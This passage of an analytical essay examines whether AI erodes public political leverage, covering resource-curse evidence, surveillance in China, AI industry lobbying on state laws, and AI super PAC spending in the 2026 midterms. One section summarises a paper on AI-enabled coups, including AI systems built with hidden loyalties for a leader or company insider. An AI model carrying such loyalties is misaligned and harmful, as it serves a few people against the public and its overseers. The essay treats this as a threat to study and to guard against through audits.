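Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then to replace more senior people, until firms and governments get most of their income from AI and little from human work. Companies and governments currently have a selfish reason to pay for schools, health and training, because they need capable workers. Drago and Laine argue that without this reason, much of the investment would disappear. They want to spread AI widely enough that individuals remain economically useful, to strengthen democratic institutions, and to defend against AI disasters with better technology so that governments have less reason to centralise control.

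The argument that people lose political leverage when their labour is no longer needed is about incentives. Like Kulveit and colleagues' argument, it assumes that AI replaces most human work. Evidence from oil-rich countries supports the claim about incentives better than the claim that people lose leverage. According to Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That does not mean it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its GDP in 1995, and it remained a democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

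In a democracy, people might keep political leverage through voting even when their labour is no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are wary of cutting their pensions, because pensioners vote. Employers may badly need migrant workers, but politicians can usually ignore those without citizenship. If leverage came mainly from being needed at work, these migrants would have more of it than pensioners.

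Pensioners' political influence is a serious objection to the claim that people lose their political leverage along with their jobs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the taxes that pay for pensions come largely from wages. There has never been a democracy in which nearly everyone was in the pensioners' position. Votes also help people get a safeguard only if enough of them care about it and it can get past the veto points.

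People may also own capital. A household with $100,000 in shares that pay 4% a year gets $4,000. If AI made the shares ten times as valuable and the payments grew with them, it would get $40,000, which could replace a wage. But owning shares would not replace the leverage of a strike, because a small shareholder who withdraws her money just sells her shares to someone else. Households without shares would have neither the income nor the leverage.

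The vote is the strongest leverage people would keep, but it depends on certain kinds of work. Someone has to count the ballots, and the army and police have to accept the result.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Germany became a democracy in 1919 after its army collapsed. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, army units were in revolt, and the old elite gave way to avoid something worse. Rulers who want to ignore an election or crush a protest need thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

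*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could let a few people seize power without the cooperation of many others, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later uses. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into computer networks, work that used to require large teams.

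Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is. Armies might also be slow to hand decisions about force to machines, since generals have their own power to lose. But the argument doesn't depend on AI replacing most workers. A country could still employ nearly everyone in shops, schools and hospitals and yet have an army that could not disobey its commander. It could also automate most of its offices and keep human soldiers, judges and election officials. Figures on total employment would not show whether people in those roles had been replaced.

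Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest forbidding AI systems from helping with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions. These measures would restrict heads of state as well as companies. A president who expected to command an automated army would have his own reason to block or quietly weaken them.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

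There is some evidence of a government using AI to reduce people's leverage, though through surveillance, not by replacing their labour. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, matched records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

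The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. People are more willing to protest in good weather, but good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since protests often die down on their own. However, the records of unrest come from news reports, and a government that monitors protesters effectively may also be able to keep protests out of the news.

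Beraja, Kao and colleagues also found that technology companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years than before, including products for private customers. The government's fear of protest led it to fund better AI, which helped it prevent protest. In the model of the vote, this means there are fewer years in which revolt is possible, and eventually there may be none.

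China had no competitive national elections for the technology to undermine, so the study cannot show what the same purchases would do in a democracy, where voters can remove a government that spies on them and courts can restrict what the police buy. But police in a democracy also want to prevent disorder, and a legislature that tries to limit their use of facial recognition will usually have to overcome objections from its own government's security services, whatever AI companies think.

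## Has the AI industry been able to stop laws it opposed?

AI companies have lobbied over AI laws since 2023, so there is a record of how often they succeeded. If the closing-window argument is right, they should already be good at blocking laws and have become better at it as they grew.

This record is only a rough test of whether AI companies could block safeguards for human influence. Most of the laws deal with disasters, discrimination or transparency, and none would give the public votes inside AI companies, as Sanders's fund would. Companies would probably fight a law like that much harder. They also rarely agree, so it matters which companies opposed each law.

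### California's veto

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

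OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it, as did dozens of current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

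The opponents lost in the legislature, where the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. In the 80-seat Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had won.

Earlier that month Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that with bills like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He was unusually frank about how much access to a governor matters, but his remark doesn't prove that the companies changed his mind, because Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, and more than 125 actors and other entertainers were urging him to sign it.

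Newsom's official reason was that the bill covered only the largest models and did not consider whether they were used in risky settings. Yet a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which also covers only large developers. According to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, they must publish an explanation of how they apply safety standards and file a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, and the state collects reports of safety incidents. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

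The earlier bill's focus on large models was probably not why it was vetoed. The veto delayed legislation by a year and eliminated the strictest parts of the proposal, but California still enacted a law.

### New York, Colorado, Illinois and Europe

Technology trade groups opposed New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers later amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law still requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the version Hochul signed and asked for a federal law as well.

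Colorado passed a different kind of law in 2024, aimed at discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite publicly expressing misgivings, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI and the federal Justice Department then sued the state. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stricter rules, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

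It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits achieved, since Polis had wanted changes from the start. But the old law had never taken effect, so nobody had yet benefited from it or had much reason to defend it. That made it easier to replace than a law that had been in force for five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposing sides in Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI was supporting a bill that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). Anthropic was supporting a bill that would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would set up an incident reporting system. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315. Because the two companies were divided, its passage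 is weak evidence about what the industry as a whole can stop.

The European Union postponed part of a law it had already passed, the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. They included Mistral, which develops AI models, but also Airbus and other manufacturers that mostly buy AI from others. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The companies got a large part of what they asked for, but the technical standards they needed to comply were also late, so the EU might have postponed the rules anyway.

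### Trying to override the states

Stopping state laws one at a time is slow, and many companies would prefer federal preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI offered the government cooperation in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, told Roll Call that it wanted "one national standard".

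In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the first attempt to stop state AI laws by proposing to cut federal funding to states that enforced them over the next ten years. He put the proposal in the budget bill, which did not need 60 votes in the Senate because it went through reconciliation. Minkin, in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, describes the proposal as "heavily backed by Big Tech", though Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it.

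The Senate still voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and the budget bill passed without it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wants stronger protection for children online, had negotiated with Cruz over a compromise before leading the effort to remove the ban. This is the clearest defeat the industry has suffered, and it happened even though Republicans held the Senate majority and a budget bill is one of the easiest ways to get a law through Congress.

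Supporters tried again in November, when Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said he would add a version of the ban to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed him. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) reports that neither the members of both parties drafting the bill nor prominent Republican governors supported the ban. The defence bill became law without it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". Cruz was asking the states to give up their laws before Congress had written any to replace them.

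Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave several federal agencies tasks:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
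- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when existing federal law already overrides state AI laws.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the order cannot override any state law by itself. He opposes preemption, but Roll Call also reports that only Congress can override state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties objected to the order, including Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, who said his state would go on regulating AI.

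The agencies carried it out slowly. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list, the FTC's statement and the FCC's proceeding had all stalled, according to the National Law Review. In March the White House published its legislative proposals, a four-page document that did not override any law. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. By then Colorado had replaced its law, and at the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

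The order may still have had some effect, because a state facing a lawsuit and a loss of funding has a reason to soften its law before any judge rules. The timing in Colorado is consistent with this, but California, New York and Illinois have kept their laws.

The companies that want preemption also have limited time to get it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because states keep adopting different laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). Connecticut had passed an AI bill with votes from both parties less than two weeks earlier. These companies will probably also get a worse deal if they wait, since Democrats will control Congress from January and the leading House bill on preemption is being redrafted to leave stricter state laws in place.

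### Nvidia and chip sales to China

The industry's biggest success in Washington was getting permission to sell restricted chips to China, which did not need a vote in Congress. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, and the United States restricts which of them it can sell to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became close to Trump and lobbied him for months. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Not all AI companies wanted this. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, has long argued for tight controls.

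According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. So Huang got the policy he wanted, but Nvidia has sold little under it.

At the end of October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors to do so.

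In the same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the next defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress had not settled the text by the start of December. The previous year's defence bill had been used in an attempt to help AI companies.

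Nvidia's case also suggests that a favour from the president can be fragile. The policy changed little between December 2025 and October 2026, but once the issue became a scandal, members of both parties had a reason to attack it.

The executive branch has acted against AI companies too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline while it negotiated, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI also had to delay a new model. Anthropic's record lobbying spending did not prevent the export controls.

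### What the companies spend on lobbying

The table gives federal lobbying by four companies in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 (April to September only) |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Most of the 2024 and 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Some appear there directly, and others are calculated from its growth rates and running totals. The 2023 figures for Meta and Anthropic and the 2024 figure for Anthropic come from the website PowerMap (2026). They are less reliable because PowerMap lists Meta's 2025 total as its 2024 total. The 2026 figures are sums of quarterly amounts from Munis,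 Infobae, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and, for Meta's third quarter, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Companies count lobbying differently. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. The totals also depend on whose filings are included. Infobae adds up the three companies' own reports for the third quarter of 2026 and gets $5.8 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog organisation POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different definitions, though these alone would not make the same filings add up to two different sums. For the second quarter, Axios gives $3.6 million for Google, and Issue One gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet.

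Even with these problems, the difference between the newer and older companies is clear. Anthropic spent almost twice as much on lobbying in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Meta spent slightly less in those nine months than in the same months a year earlier. Google's own spending was $3.0 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios, and $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's rose from $2.3 million to $2.7 million over the same period. The industry's lobbying has grown mainly because companies that had hardly any lobbyists hired some.

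The companies spend very little on lobbying compared with their income. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, when its advertising revenue was $63.1 billion, according to Sostav's *Рост рекламных доходов крупнейших технологических платформ замедлился*, a Russian trade report. At that rate, Meta earns $5.9 million from advertising about every 12 minutes. Anthropic has been seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion and OpenAI up to $1.4 trillion, according to Infobae. At $1.5 trillion, a law that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost its owners $15 billion, more than 2,600 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

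In the lobbying contest described earlier, each side spends more when it has more at stake. Companies that spend so little may not yet have faced a federal bill they thought was both dangerous to them and likely to pass. They may also doubt that more lobbyists would help, or prefer other methods. Munis reports that AI companies and their backers had put almost $200 million into super PACs by April 2026, several times what the four companies in the table spent on lobbyists that year.

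Lobbying totals cover every subject a company raises, and Meta's lobbyists spend much of their time on child safety and privacy. The totals also don't show which side a company is on. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants stricter AI rules, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Groups that have complaints about AI also lobby. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, more than Google, and one of the subjects it raised was age discrimination by hiring software.

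Executive Order 14365 did not impose a moratorium on AI regulation, although Issue One says it did and cites it as an example of how the companies' spending in 2025 "paid off". Exame is more careful, noting that a declared expense does not show that a proposal passed or that a company got favourable treatment.

### Better at weakening laws than at passing them

| Measure | What companies wanted | Disagreement among companies | Result by December 2026 |
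|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | OpenAI and groups representing Google and Meta wanted it stopped | Musk supported it, and Anthropic leaned towards it | Stopped by veto in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Many preferred a federal standard | Anthropic endorsed it | Passed in 2025, without the liability and shutdown rules of SB 1047 |
| New York RAISE Act | Trade groups opposed it | OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the final version | Passed in 2025, then weakened |
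| Colorado AI Act | xAI sued to stop it | Little visible | Passed in 2024, delayed in 2025, replaced by a weaker law in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI wanted limits on liability in another bill | Anthropic supported a rival bill | Passed in 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules | A two-year pause | Many of those asking were users of AI | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Large technology companies supported it | Anthropic's chief executive opposed it | Failed 99–1 in July 2025 |
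| Ban in the defence bill | The same | The same | Failed in December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | An end to differing state laws | Not all wanted state laws overridden | Signed, but overrides no state law by itself |
| FTC statement | The same | The same | Still a proposal |
| H200 chip sales to China | Nvidia wanted permission | Anthropic wanted tight controls | Allowed in December 2025, under attack since November 2026 |

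Five of the six measures that put duties on AI companies are now law in some form, and only SB 1047 failed outright. New York, Colorado and the EU each weakened or postponed their laws after legislators had voted for them. Attempts to override state laws have produced no statute or court ruling. The companies have therefore done better at weakening laws than at stopping them or getting their own passed.

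Veto points are part of the reason. The two governors who changed the most important state laws did so at the last stage, after the companies had lost in the legislature. But the companies that wanted preemption also asked for a lot and offered little in return. A federal law with real safety requirements and a ceiling on state rules might have done better in 2025 than the proposed ten-year ban on those rules.

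So far, the AI industry has not won more often as it has grown richer. Its one complete victory, over SB 1047, came in 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $3 million on lobbying that whole year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent nearly twice that, and Nvidia's market value was about five times what it had been at the end of 2023. Yet the industry has not stopped any of the laws in the table since SB 1047.

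This is weak evidence that size does not help companies block laws. There are only 11 cases, and later bills may have passed because legislators had already removed the provisions companies would fight hardest. Wiener dropped liability for harm before SB 53 reached Newsom. If legislators stop proposing such provisions after one veto, companies can become more powerful while appearing to lose more often. Public attention to AI was also higher in 2026 than in 2024, which would make it harder for any company to block a law and could hide the effect of its growth.

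Party control does not explain much of the difference between the states. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois all had Democratic governors, and Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another. Party control also does not explain why preemption failed, since Congress twice declined to pass it while Republicans controlled both houses. Competition between states and the politicians' own ambitions probably also mattered. A governor whose state depends on taxes from technology companies has reasons to listen to them even if they don't hire lobbyists.

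The president matters more. Trump signed the order against state laws, his Justice Department sued Colorado, and his administration approved the chip sales. Issue One notes that he also appointed Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, to a White House advisory council on AI. But Trump also says he wants the United States to beat China in AI, so he might have done much of this without being asked. It is unclear from these cases how much the companies influenced him. A different president could undo the order and the chip approvals without a vote in Congress.

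The lack of a general federal AI law is the hardest result to interpret. By October 2026 members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them meant to reduce harm, according to POGO. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. It had strong support from both parties, but it imposes no safety rules on the companies that develop AI models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says AI companies' lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)).

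If companies did persuade Congress to do nothing, that would be a bigger success than any in the table. But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and most bills on any subject die in committee. Without records of why particular AI bills stalled, nobody can say how many would have passed if the companies had stayed out.

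## Did AI money decide elections in 2026?

Elections leave a better record of what AI donors were trying to achieve than stalled bills do, because super PACs have to report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend for and against each candidate. In the 2026 midterms, two super PAC networks on opposite sides of the AI regulation debate each spent tens of millions of dollars. Much of the money on both sides came from people and companies in the AI industry.

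### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It has a committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), a nonprofit arm can run issue ads without disclosing who paid for them.

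Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency rules for the leading AI companies and controls on chip exports, and it opposes preemption of state laws. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), about half of the money Public First's nonprofit arm has raised came from Anthropic, which required that its gift not be spent on elections. Such a gift may still free up other donors' money for campaigns.

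The amounts raised in the table come from Scripps News, and the other figures come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, with state laws left in force |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

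These totals are hard to reconcile. If Leading the Future had received $125 million and spent $54 million, it would have had about $71 million left, but Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million. Some of the $125 million may have been unpaid pledges, and some may have gone to the nonprofit arm. Public First's $63 million is also hard to square with a condition that put Anthropic's share off limits, unless it raised more later or counts issue ads as midterm spending. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, while the two networks' own totals add up to $117 million.

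Meta also set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, started in June 2026 to fight groups like Leading the Future.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raises a very large sum, spends it against politicians who want tighter rules, and rewards friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 the crypto industry spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, lost his seat. The next Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar.

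The strategy was always likely to be harder to use for AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was growing faster than many in both parties had expected.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, in November 2025. Bores, a New York State assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. He was far from the front-runner, and Weigel thought the attack helped him by letting him campaign as the man the AI industry feared.

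The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores alone, about $8 million opposing him and $13 million supporting him, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. Other counts of the money behind him are higher. NDTV Profit reports $15 million from Public First, and Fortune (2026) reports $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules. On any of these counts, Bores's side spent more than $1.50 for every dollar spent against him.

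Bores lost on 23 June to his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher, who led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. Governor Hochul, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman had endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, but Lasher also supports AI regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

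Nobody can tell whether the money decided the result. The four-point gap was small enough for $8 million of attacks to have mattered, but Leading the Future's opposition also brought Bores money he would not otherwise have had.

The attack may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at Bores. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Politicians who decide not to sponsor a bill rarely announce the decision, so any effect would be hard to see.

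The harm to Leading the Future was easier to see. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's role, and he backed out of a planned $25 million donation. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

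OpenAI's staff probably did more to limit Leading the Future's budget than any voter or legislator. They could do this because the company needs them, and according to the closing-window argument, that kind of leverage will disappear.

### Why 41 out of 48 says little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. But a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. A network that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would also have a success rate of 85% (41 of 48).

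Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates Fairshake's races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and only 31% of that had gone to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated as competitive. When it did take risks, it usually lost:

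- In South Carolina's Senate race, American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024.
- American Mission spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and more than $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both were Republicans, and both lost House races.
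- In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz held a closely contested House seat. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 on him in the primaries.

Public First lost races too, including several in which it backed Republicans. The best-known winners it backed were Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 law. Both won House seats. Rutinel's win is better evidence of how voters see AI regulation, because he made his record on AI central to his campaign and beat a sitting Republican. But a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire also supported him, and Democrats took 29 House seats from Republicans that night.

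In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan relays, so party explains much of the pattern there. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. The Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republicans and has no particular interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its top five races. The crypto industry's biggest loss was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate and he won. These other donors' losses suggest that AI money was not uniquely unpopular.

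Winning candidates may also disagree with the network that helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulations. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

### What campaign money buys

Political scientists have long doubted that campaign spending changes many votes in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. It found larger effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters have no party label to guide them.

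Television advertising can have a somewhat larger effect. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring areas that saw different amounts of advertising in elections from 2000 to 2018. Advertising affected the vote at every level, and much more in contests for lower offices than for president. These studies cover ordinary campaigning, not AI systems that argue with voters individually.

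According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries because it thought money worked better there. In a safe seat, the primary in effect chooses the member of Congress, and few people vote in it.

Giving money to likely winners makes sense for a donor who wants access. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members. When the request described the members as donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. Access does not guarantee a vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and in three out of four instances contributions had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect.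 But most ways to stop a bill, such as leaving it in committee, do not appear in recorded votes.

So a network can lose nearly all its close races and still improve its chances of blocking a law. Whether Leading the Future has improved its chances will depend on how its 41 winners act from January.

### What voters said about AI

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo. The measures ranged from a 180-day pause in Maine to a ban in Ohio, though the researchers also count a Kansas measure on battery storage. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Most Americans had no such measure on their ballots, and the places that did were probably already more hostile to data centres.

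National surveys suggest the same. The NBC figures in the table come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* and from NDTV Profit. Gold cites the Gallup poll.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | Whether government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agreed |
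| Talking Points Memo's researchers, August 2026 | 1,000 US adults, nationally representative | Building data centres in their community | 65% opposed |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| The same | Midterm voters | A new data centre in their community | 76% opposed |
| The same | Midterm voters | Whether AI will do society more harm than good | Two-thirds said more harm |

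Nazzaro and Frazin describe the NBC question about voting as covering data centres, while Lau and colleagues say it covered AI and data centres together. Either way, people who call an issue "major" when a pollster names it may not have voted because of it. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher in the exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that the CBS exit poll of thousands of voters also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of them, but not the most important issue.

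The August survey gives the best evidence of a link between opposition to data centres and voting. Among opponents, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with intending to vote Democratic after controls for party, ideology and demographics. But Democrats had campaigned on the subject for months, so some voters may have taken their view of data centres from the party they already preferred.

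People also gave reasons that have little to do with human influence over the economy. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, the reason closest to the concern behind safeguards.

These votes still gave people some leverage. A data centre needs land, water and a connection to the grid, and a town can refuse them even if the company doesn't need local workers. The company can then go to another town or abroad, so this leverage is strongest when many places refuse at once. It may not last, because a town has little left to withhold once the data centre is running.

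### Quiet politics

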